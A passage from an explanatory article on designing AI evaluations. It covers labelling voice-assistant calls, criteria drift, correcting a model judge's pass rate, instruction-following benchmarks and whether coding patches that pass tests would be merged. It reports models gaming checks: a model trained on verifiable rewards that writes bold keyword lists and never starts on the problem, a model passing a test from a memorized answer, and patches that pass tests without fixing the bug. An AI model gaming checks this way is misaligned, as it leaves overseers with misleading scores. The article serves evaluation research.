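- It doesn't mention the mechanics, for example by saying that it is "triggering" a transfer.

A call passed only if it met all four. On calls labelled "should not transfer", the assistant passed automatically if no transfer happened.

### Choosing a failure before reading the calls

Husain's first objection is that Claude asked them to pick a failure before they had read the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether bad transfers were common or whether something else mattered more.

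A case from another company supports this. Eve's *the eval harness behind our voice agent* describes a bug that sent some callers of law firms to the wrong number. The company found the affected calls and turned them into tests. It says this cut misdials by two thirds, but doesn't say how many there were. None of Claude's four conditions covers the number dialled, so an assistant that asked once, went silent and connected the caller to a stranger would pass.

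Husain also objects that Claude asked for approval without showing enough context. At one point it gave the total for each label and asked, "Would you have scored any case differently?", which nobody can answer from totals. Husain and Flath eventually had Claude build a web page for reading and labelling the calls.

Husain has a stake in this because he published a competing set of eval tools, but he was also impressed by how many real problems Claude found in the conversations. The tool's design is closer to Husain's advice than the exercise suggests. Martin (2026) explains in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* that Claude should look for real transcripts first and wait for a person to confirm the inputs. LangChain's similar tool, which Trivedy (2026) introduces in *Towards Automating Eval Engineering*, also has a person approve each eval, though approval is only useful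 if that person has read enough to reject one.

Labels proposed by a model are risky for the same reason. Suppose Claude labels 100 calls and gets ten wrong, and someone skimming the file notices three. The other seven errors become ground truth. If the assistant runs on a similar model, it may make the same mistakes and still pass the check.

A person can check the proposed labels by labelling 50 random calls without seeing the proposals. If the person disagrees with six, the 95% Wilson interval for the disagreement rate is about 6% to 24%, and somebody should read the remaining calls carefully.

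### Splitting the verdict

Suppose the assistant asks for consent twice on 30 of 100 transfers. The developers fix this, but the new version talks over the transfer on 30 calls. The combined pass rate is 70% both times, so the developers can't see that they have fixed one fault and introduced another.

Husain would prefer a separate check for each failure, or at least to separate the conditions that code can check from the one that needs a model judge. Here is one way to split the verdict, with an extra check for the transfer decision and another for the number:

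| Check | Method | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred if and only if the label says to | Code | Passes a transfer to the wrong number |
| Called the right number | Code | Fails a valid alternative number missing from the label |
| Asked for consent once | Model judge | Counts "Anything else before I connect you?" as a second request |
| Silent between consent and transfer | Code | Treats "Sure, but what's the rent?" as consent |
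| Silent during and after the transfer | Code | Misses speech that overlaps with the transfer |
| Didn't mention the mechanics | Code | Fails "Is your smoke alarm still triggering?" |

Husain assigns the fourth check to code, but it may need help from a judge or a person, because code can't easily tell when a caller has consented. The two checks for silence also need timestamps. OpenAI warns in its guidance on voice agents that speech and tool calls can overlap, so the order of lines in a transcript may not show who was speaking when.

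The checks on how the assistant carried out a transfer should apply only to calls with a transfer. Suppose 60 of 100 calls correctly have no transfer, and the assistant talks during 10 of the 40 transfers. Its score for staying silent is 90% if the 60 calls without a transfer count as passes, but 75% if only the transfers are scored.

The automatic pass also ignores everything else on a "should not transfer" call. An assistant that hung up on the caller would pass.

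A team that splits its checks can still report one number. In *AI Evals: Everything You Need to Know*, a regularly updated FAQ, Husain and Shreya Shankar recommend a "pass-all" rate, the share of cases that pass every check, with the rate for each check also available. Anthropic's *Test plugins with evals* describes a suitable format, in which each case has one or more pass-fail graders. The pass-all rate falls as a team adds checks, so developers should compare it only between runs that used the same checks.

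### Criteria drift

Reading first helps people choose a failure and also changes what they count as one. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this change "criteria drift" after watching nine people who build products on language models.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was instructed to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks for the model's outputs with a tool called EvalGen, and they thought aloud as they worked.

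In EvalGen, GPT-4 proposes criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several candidate checks for each one, either as code or as a prompt for a model judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen then keeps the check that best matches the user's marks.

Seven participants settled on criteria before grading, mostly starting from GPT-4's suggestions, and two others graded some outputs first. One of the seven later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

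Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they decided that only most of the entities had to be proper nouns. Several participants realised they needed to change earlier grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad, despite thinking it was fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

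Hashtags show why it is hard to write the rule in advance. If a tweet contains "#Nike", the model might extract "#Nike", extract "Nike", or leave it out. One participant wanted the whole hashtag left out, and another only wanted the # removed. Both had a criterion against hashtags, and both got the same code, which looked for the # character. The code matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The instruction had seemed clear until the model extracted "Nike", which was acceptable under the second participant's reading but not the first's.

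The study is small, and its participants had answered a call for people interested in validating evaluators. Most also used a task the researchers gave them, so their views may have been less settled than they would be about their own product. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, but forty minutes is too short to test this.

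The FAQ also warns of a lot of drift, based on Husain and Shankar's experience teaching more than 5,000 people. But that isn't an independent test, since it is teaching experience and one of them was among the original researchers. A good test would have two groups label the same conversations twice, with one group reading 100 other conversations in between and the other reading none. If the first group changed more labels, reading would be the likely cause. The second group's changes would measure ordinary inconsistency.

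Shankar and colleagues studied verdicts on responses. Labels on conversations, such as "transfer this caller", may change less because they don't depend on what the model wrote. They still change when someone finds a case the rule wasn't written for. OpenAI's rule for targeted edits in canvas changed for this reason, and so did the airline policy after Claude found a loophole.

Changing the criteria during labelling can improve the labels or just make the criteria easier to meet. Adding a rule about hashtags after seeing "#Nike" is an improvement. Relaxing "all proper nouns" to "most" might be one too, if the original rule was needlessly strict, but it might also mean that the participants had got used to a weak model. To help tell the difference, the team can ask whether it would still want the new rule if the model had never broken the old one.

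### A procedure for labels that will change

Since labels are likely to change, developers should make them easy to revise. They can start by reading real conversations and writing free-form notes about anything that seems wrong, then group the notes and count how often each problem occurs. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar (July 2025) suggested reading at least 100 conversations. Their 2026 FAQ keeps a pool of about 100 but has a person annotate only the first 30 without help. An AI agent then looks for similar problems in the rest, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The person goes first because early suggestions from the agent can bias their judgment.

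The team then picks one problem and writes a rule for it. For the leasing assistant, the first version might be "Transfer the call if the caller asks for a person." Labelling a few dozen calls will probably turn up some that don't fit (these are invented):

| Call | Label under the first rule | Label under the revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I talk to someone about my lease?" | Transfer | Transfer |
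| "Am I talking to a real person?" | Unclear | Do not transfer, and answer honestly |
| "Get me a human," at 11 PM with the office closed | Transfer | Do not transfer, and take a message |
| "Water is coming through my ceiling" | Do not transfer | Transfer to the emergency line |

After revising the rule, the team has to recheck the labels on old calls. If the team applies the new rule only to new calls, two identical calls can have opposite labels, and no assistant can pass both. Relabelling only the calls the assistant failed would be worse because, as with web search, it can only raise the score.

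The developers should store each label with the rule version, date, labeller and reason. When the rule changes, they can find the affected cases and score the old and new assistants against the same version of the rule.

The team can read fewer conversations once new ones stop revealing new problems, but it can't stop reading entirely. As a rule of thumb, the FAQ suggests reading 10 to 20 conversations a week, and at least 100 new ones after a major change to the product.

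Martin suggests checking the finished set with a stronger model, which should usually score higher. If it doesn't, the cases may be ambiguous or the grader faulty. Martin also warns against filling the set with cases that the current model fails. Developers should be able to explain why a case is hard without mentioning the model.

### Pass-fail or a scale from 1 to 5

Whether the assistant transferred a call is a yes-or-no question, but people could also rate how smoothly it did so from 1 to 5. Husain and Shankar advise against such ratings because, they argue, people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions. They would instead split a broad quality into several pass-fail checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in a reply. Martin likewise recommends giving model judges a list of checkable claims.

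They also claim that scales need larger samples to detect a difference. This is doubtful when people use the scale consistently, because turning a rating into a pass or fail discards information. If scores follow a bell curve and developers split them at the middle, they need about 57% more responses to detect a small shift in the average. A scale loses this advantage if the ratings are noisy enough.

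Some participants' comments in the EvalGen study also favour finer distinctions. One pointed out that outputs must always meet some criteria but can sometimes fail others. Shankar and colleagues suggest that tracking a quantity such as word count can be more useful for debugging than enforcing a fixed limit.

For the leasing assistant, pass-fail seems better than a numeric score for anything the rule covers, because people who disagree over a pass go back to the wording of the rule, which they often don't do when they disagree between a 3 and a 4. The length of an awkward silence before a transfer should still be recorded in seconds, at least until the team knows how long a silence callers will tolerate.

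### One expert or a panel

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give one expert the final say on labels. This avoids long arguments and keeps the standard consistent. For larger organisations, or products that span several cultures, they suggest having several people label the same examples independently, measure their agreement, and discuss the differences. The team then adds a rule or an example to the guide for each disputed case and relabels the examples affected by the change.

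Shankar and colleagues instead raise the possibility of majority votes, because their participants graded inconsistently. A vote can hide real differences of opinion, as the clinicians' verdicts on ChatGPT showed. But relying on a single expert hides them completely, and that expert's grading can change over time without anyone noticing.

The choice between one labeller and several should probably depend on whether anyone has the authority to settle the question. A leasing company can decide whether callers may reach a person after hours, so one manager can label those calls. But no manager can settle what is safe to tell a suicidal caller just by deciding it. Even when one expert decides, having a second person label 50 calls independently is an easy way to find unclear rules.

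### Correcting a model judge's pass rate

Once the team trusts its labels, it can use them to measure a model judge, such as the one that checks whether the assistant asked for consent once. Overall agreement with the expert isn't enough, because when most calls are good, a judge that passes every call will usually match the expert's labels.

The team needs two rates. Let $s$ be the share of true passes that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of true fails that it fails. "True" here means according to the expert. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge passes a share $s$ of the good calls and wrongly passes a share $1-f$ of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

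$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-f)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + f - 1}{s + f - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge passes 95% of true passes and fails 85% of true fails, and it passes 80% of new calls. The estimate is

$$\theta = \frac{0.80 + 0.85 - 1}{0.95 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.65}{0.80} \approx 0.81$$

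The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. At other pass rates, the same judge can be further off:

| Observed pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 31% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 94% |
| 97% | 102.5% |

The last row is impossible, so either the sample was unlucky or the judge's error rates on these calls differ from the ones the team measured.

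The two rates are easy to mix up. Husain and Shankar call $f$ the true positive rate because "positive" in their FAQ means that an error is present, while other writers use "positive" for a pass. Swapping 95% and 85% in the example would give 94% instead of 81%.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. In one of Shankar and colleagues' tests, EvalGen's checks caught a third of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. People accepted 68% of the outputs, but the checks would have passed a little over 80%. The formula can correct this overestimate, but its denominator is only 0.23, so a five-point error in the observed pass rate would move the estimate by about 22 points.

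### Why the labels must be held out

The two rates have to come from labelled calls that weren't used to build the judge. Developers usually improve a judge by reading its mistakes and changing its prompt, so after many rounds it may fit those calls better than new ones. Suppose it passes 95% of true passes on the calls used for tuning but 85% on new ones. With the other numbers unchanged, a team that used the 95% rate would report 81% when the correct estimate is 93%.

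Husain and Shankar suggest labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure. Between 10% and 20% of these can go into the judge's prompt as examples. The team splits the rest equally between a development set, for improving the judge, and a test set that it does not use until the end. Husain and Shankar recommend 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails in each set where possible.

Those numbers leave a lot of uncertainty. If the judge passes 38 of 40 true passes, the Wilson interval for $s$ runs from about 83% to 99%. With an observed pass rate of 80% and $f$ fixed at 85%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 78% to 95%. Uncertainty about $f$ from 40 true fails matters less because most calls are passes. It gives a range of 77% to 83%. A team that mainly wants an accurate pass rate should therefore label extra passes, while a team that wants to catch failures should label extra fails.

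Some classifiers return a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off for a fail. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warns that people often keep the default of 0.50 without checking it. Moving the cut-off changes both $s$ and $f$, so the team should choose it on the development set and then measure the rates on the test set.

Martin advises against using the same model as both judge and assistant, while Husain and Shankar say it is usually fine if the judge matches human labels on the test set. Husain and Shankar's advice seems reasonable for tracking one assistant. When comparing two assistants, the team should measure the judge's rates separately for each, since a judge that favours its own model's style will have a different $f$ for that model.

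The team also has to measure the rates again whenever the rule changes. If the team decides that callers must confirm twice before a transfer to the emergency line, some of the expert's old passes become fails, and a judge that matched the old labels may be wrong about those calls.

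## Writing constraints and software tests that poor work can pass

A leasing company can describe a good call transfer in about half a dozen checks. Nobody has a list like that for a good essay or a good program, but developers often grade both with code. The code checks only part of what people want, such as the essay's length or whether the program passes its tests, and it can pass poor work or fail good work.

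### Instructions that a program can verify

Some instructions are easy to verify, such as writing more than 400 words or using no commas. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 kinds of instruction like these, including rules about length, required and forbidden words, format and capital letters.

The researchers made the 541 prompts by attaching one to three instructions to a basic request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then reviewed every prompt by hand. The labels come from the attached instructions, so if an instruction sets a limit of 50 words, the check uses the same limit.

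Each response gets a strict verdict and a loose one:

```python
def strict(response, followed):
    return followed(response)

def loose(response, followed):
    return any(followed(v) for v in versions(response))
```

Here `followed` is the check for one instruction, and `versions` returns the original response and seven edited copies. The edits remove the asterisks that mark bold text, the first line (in case it is "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or some combination of these. Both verdicts can be wrong, as these examples show (the second and third responses are invented):

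| Instruction | Response | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with "P.S. I do like the cake" | Ends with the right words, partly in bold | Fail | Pass |
| Use at most 50 words | A six-word opening line, then 48 words | Fail | Pass |
| Say who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words | "I like ice." | Pass | Pass |

The strict verdict in the first row is a false fail, and the loose verdict in the second row is a false pass. Both verdicts in the third row are false passes, because the code only counts the words.

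In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict standard and 79.3% by the loose one. The difference is only 13 prompts, so someone could read those responses and decide which verdict was right. But they would miss any answers like "I like ice", which pass both standards.

*Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a version of the test that partly fixes this problem. It gives zero to any response that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions the response follows. "I like ice" would presumably still pass, because it is coherent.

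### New constraints for models that know the old ones

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint, learning those better than the general skill of following instructions. To test this, they built IFBench, which has 58 new kinds of constraint. For example, a response must contain two statements for every question it includes. The 300 prompts combine these constraints with unreleased requests from real chatbot users, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its request.

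GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval but only 28.9% on IFBench.

This gap probably overstates the overfitting, because the researchers deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. Adding more of IFEval's own constraints to the training data raised scores on IFEval but changed scores on IFBench much less. In another experiment, they trained a model on limits in one range and tested it on limits in another. For example, the maximum number of sentences might be 20 to 40 in training and 1 to 20 in the test. The model did consistently worse than one trained on the same range as the test, even though the instruction was otherwise identical.

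These scores come from models from 2025 or earlier, but researchers still use both benchmarks. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses both, along with a third, FollowBench, in which a model judges whether responses follow instructions that code can't verify, such as those about style.

### What training on the checks did to the answers

A check that can score a model can also train it. Pyatkin and colleagues had a model write several responses to each prompt, scored them with the checks, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They then tested the model on constraints from both benchmarks and on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares answers to ordinary requests with another model's answers:

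| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After training on the checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After training on the checks and a quality score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The model learned something general from training on the checks, since IFBench's constraints were not in the training data. But its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third, which Pyatkin and colleagues describe as slight harm. Its scores on school maths and general knowledge fell by one to two points, so it seems to have kept most of its abilities while giving answers that AlpacaEval's judge rated lower.

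In an extreme example, the trained model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit. The response had to include at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted passages. The model repeatedly wrote the five keywords in bold and never started on the problem.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate responses to the prompts in IFEval and IFBench, and it rated the model from before the training higher. This is weaker evidence of harm than the AlpacaEval result, because the prompts shown to the judge left out the constraints. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, an answer that follows that rule will read strangely to a judge that sees only the request for a recipe.

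To fix the problem, the researchers added a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Let $V$ be the reward from the checks and $S$ the reward model's score. The final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A score of 7 was about average. A list of bold keywords now scores lower than a decent answer that follows the same constraints, and an excellent answer that ignores them all gets no credit for its quality.

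This restored most of the AlpacaEval score, but the improvement on IFBench shrank from 19 points to between four and five. The two training runs also used different settings, so the reward model may not have caused all of that loss.

### Software that passes its tests

Software seems better suited to pass-fail checks than essays are, because programmers already write tests for it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared such tests with human review in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model's code passed all the tests written for the original human solution 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

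METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged (accepted into the project) without further work. However, 11 of the 15 had already failed the tests, so only the other four could be false passes. Since none of those four was mergeable, the Wilson interval for the true rate of mergeable work among passing submissions runs from 0% to 49%.

Those four submissions all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar automatic checks, and two had other weaknesses such as code that was hard to maintain. One didn't implement the core of the task correctly, even though it passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of these submissions mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

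Both projects are large and have strict standards, so the same code might be acceptable in a small private project. METR also used a basic agent, and more specific instructions might have fixed some of the faults.

METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem has a description and hidden tests, and a patch (a proposed change to the code) passes only if every test passes. Four maintainers (developers who decide which changes to accept) from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

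METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some rejections were for poor style, but others were because the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

METR based the adjustment on 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers now accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. This correction is the same as the one for the leasing assistant's judge if the maintainers never accept a bad patch and all 47 old patches were good. The 68% has a Wilson interval from 54% to 80%, and at the ends of that interval 34% would become 63% or 43%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

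The maintainers ignored whether a patch came with its own tests, which favoured the models. But the models couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor could, so METR doesn't treat the rejections as a limit on what the models could do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

Maintainers can't review every patch from every new model, so the coding company Cognition asked them to write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task writing the tests and other criteria for projects they knew well.

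Code runs the maintainers' tests and the project's own formatting checks. It can also limit which files the agent may change and by how much. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before a bug is fixed can't detect the bug. This check works less well for new features, because any test that calls a new function will fail on the original code, where the function doesn't exist, even if the test checks nothing useful.

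A model judge assesses the code change for qualities such as readability and good design. For open-ended tasks, a language model can also adapt the tests to the agent's function names and error messages. This avoids some false fails, but it means the verdict is no longer fully deterministic.

Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. One task asks the agent to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program, and the maintainer made this requirement a blocker. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so both versions would pass an ordinary test of the output. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings to a file, only the first line of this warning would go there.

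Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a good solution that differs from the expected one. If the bad one passes or the good one fails, the author revises the criteria. A deliberately bad answer would pass IFEval's question about the ice rink. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. They describe these errors as false passes in one place and as both false passes and false failures in another. Cognition made the comparison itself.

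Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws on more projects and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug in every place where it occurs when the user mentions only one. Some of the scores were:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
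| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models much more clearly, with Opus 5.5 leading Kimi K3 by 28 points instead of 10. But the tasks also became larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average, so it isn't clear how much of each drop in score comes from the stricter criteria.

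Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A change that fails a blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all can still lose points for lesser faults, so the score doesn't measure the share of changes that maintainers would merge. At least 49.1% of the model's changes must have passed every blocker. If those changes earned 80% of the points on average, the share would be about 61%.

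### Tests that reject good work

A low score can also come from a bad check. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later 95%. The low score was partly due to a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. A tolerance of 0.005 would accept 96.12, since the two numbers differ by 0.004991. Rounding the expected answer to as many decimals as the model gives would also work, but it would accept "96" too, and if the right answer were 0.4 it would accept "0". It is safer to tell the model how many decimals to give. Anthropic describes a similar fault in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks, where a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location.

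SWE-bench Verified has many such faults, even though three experts had reviewed each of its problems before its release. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution with a different name would crash.
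- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%, so there was very little improvement left to measure.

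METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. The upper end of the Wilson interval for that rate is 18%, far below 59.4%, but the two figures measure different things. A patch that fails a faulty test can still be wrong, and the maintainers could reject a working patch for its style. The problems also came from different selections of projects.

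After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the figure was 4.1% in a review by AI agents under human supervision.

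Models can pass some broken tasks. By the agents' lower count, 23.3% of tasks had a fault other than tests that check too little. If models could pass none of those, the highest possible score would be 76.7%. The best model reached 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the original solution.

FrontierCode also tests for things that the task description doesn't mention. This differs from the fault OpenAI found if a competent newcomer could work out the requirement from the description and the existing code. Someone who finds a bug in one function can look for it in a similar function next to it, but can't guess that a hidden test expects the name `get_annotation`. The `LOG_WARNING` blocker is harder to classify, because the task says to use the function for every warning, but a programmer might reasonably think this meant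 once per warning.

### Why work that passes can still be poor

When work passes a check but is still poor, three explanations are plausible, and each suggests a different fix. The developers may have left out a requirement that code could check. Training the model to pass the check may have made its work worse in other ways. Or the missing quality may be impossible to write as a rule.

For software, requirements missing from the tests clearly explain part of the gap. Three of the four passing submissions that METR reviewed in 2025 had formatting problems, which standard tools can detect. Even the flower-shop answer would have failed if code had checked for the correct price cut of 19.6 yuan and daily profit of 10,404 yuan. Omissions are harder to fix when nobody has thought of the missing case. Some patches in METR's second study passed the projects' own tests but didn't solve the problem.

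The Tülu experiment is the best evidence for the effect of training towards the check, because the researchers compared the same model before and after that training. No comparable experiment exists for the software results above. If training on tests were widening the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates, test scores should rise faster. METR found that they rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster, but with a standard error of 5.5, so this could be chance. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence either way.

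Models can also pass tests by using memorized answers, which raises their pass rate without making them better at programming. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only` that wasn't mentioned in the problem, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later release of the software.

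It is harder to show that a quality can't be written as a rule. OpenAI found the quality of comments in canvas hard to score automatically, so it used human raters, and FrontierCode uses a model judge for design and readability. But the `LOG_WARNING` preference was easy to state once a maintainer had a particular task in mind. No single rule for good code seems likely to work for every task and project. The maintainers rejected 15 of the 47 patches that their projects had once merged, which suggests that standards also vary between people or over time, and a rule can't match a standard that varies in this way.

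A response can have more than one explanation. Training taught Tülu to produce lists of bold keywords, but only because the checks didn't require it to answer the question.

Developers can find out which explanation matters most for their product. They can collect responses that passed the checks but that a reviewer rejected, add the missing checks that are easiest to add, and count how many of the responses now fail. If they have a version of the model from before it was trained on the checks, they can have people compare its answers with the new ones without knowing which is which. Two reviewers can then independently judge the poor responses that still pass. If they agree, a model judge with a clear description of the fault may be able to catch it. If they disagree, the developers have to decide whose standard they want before any grader can apply it.
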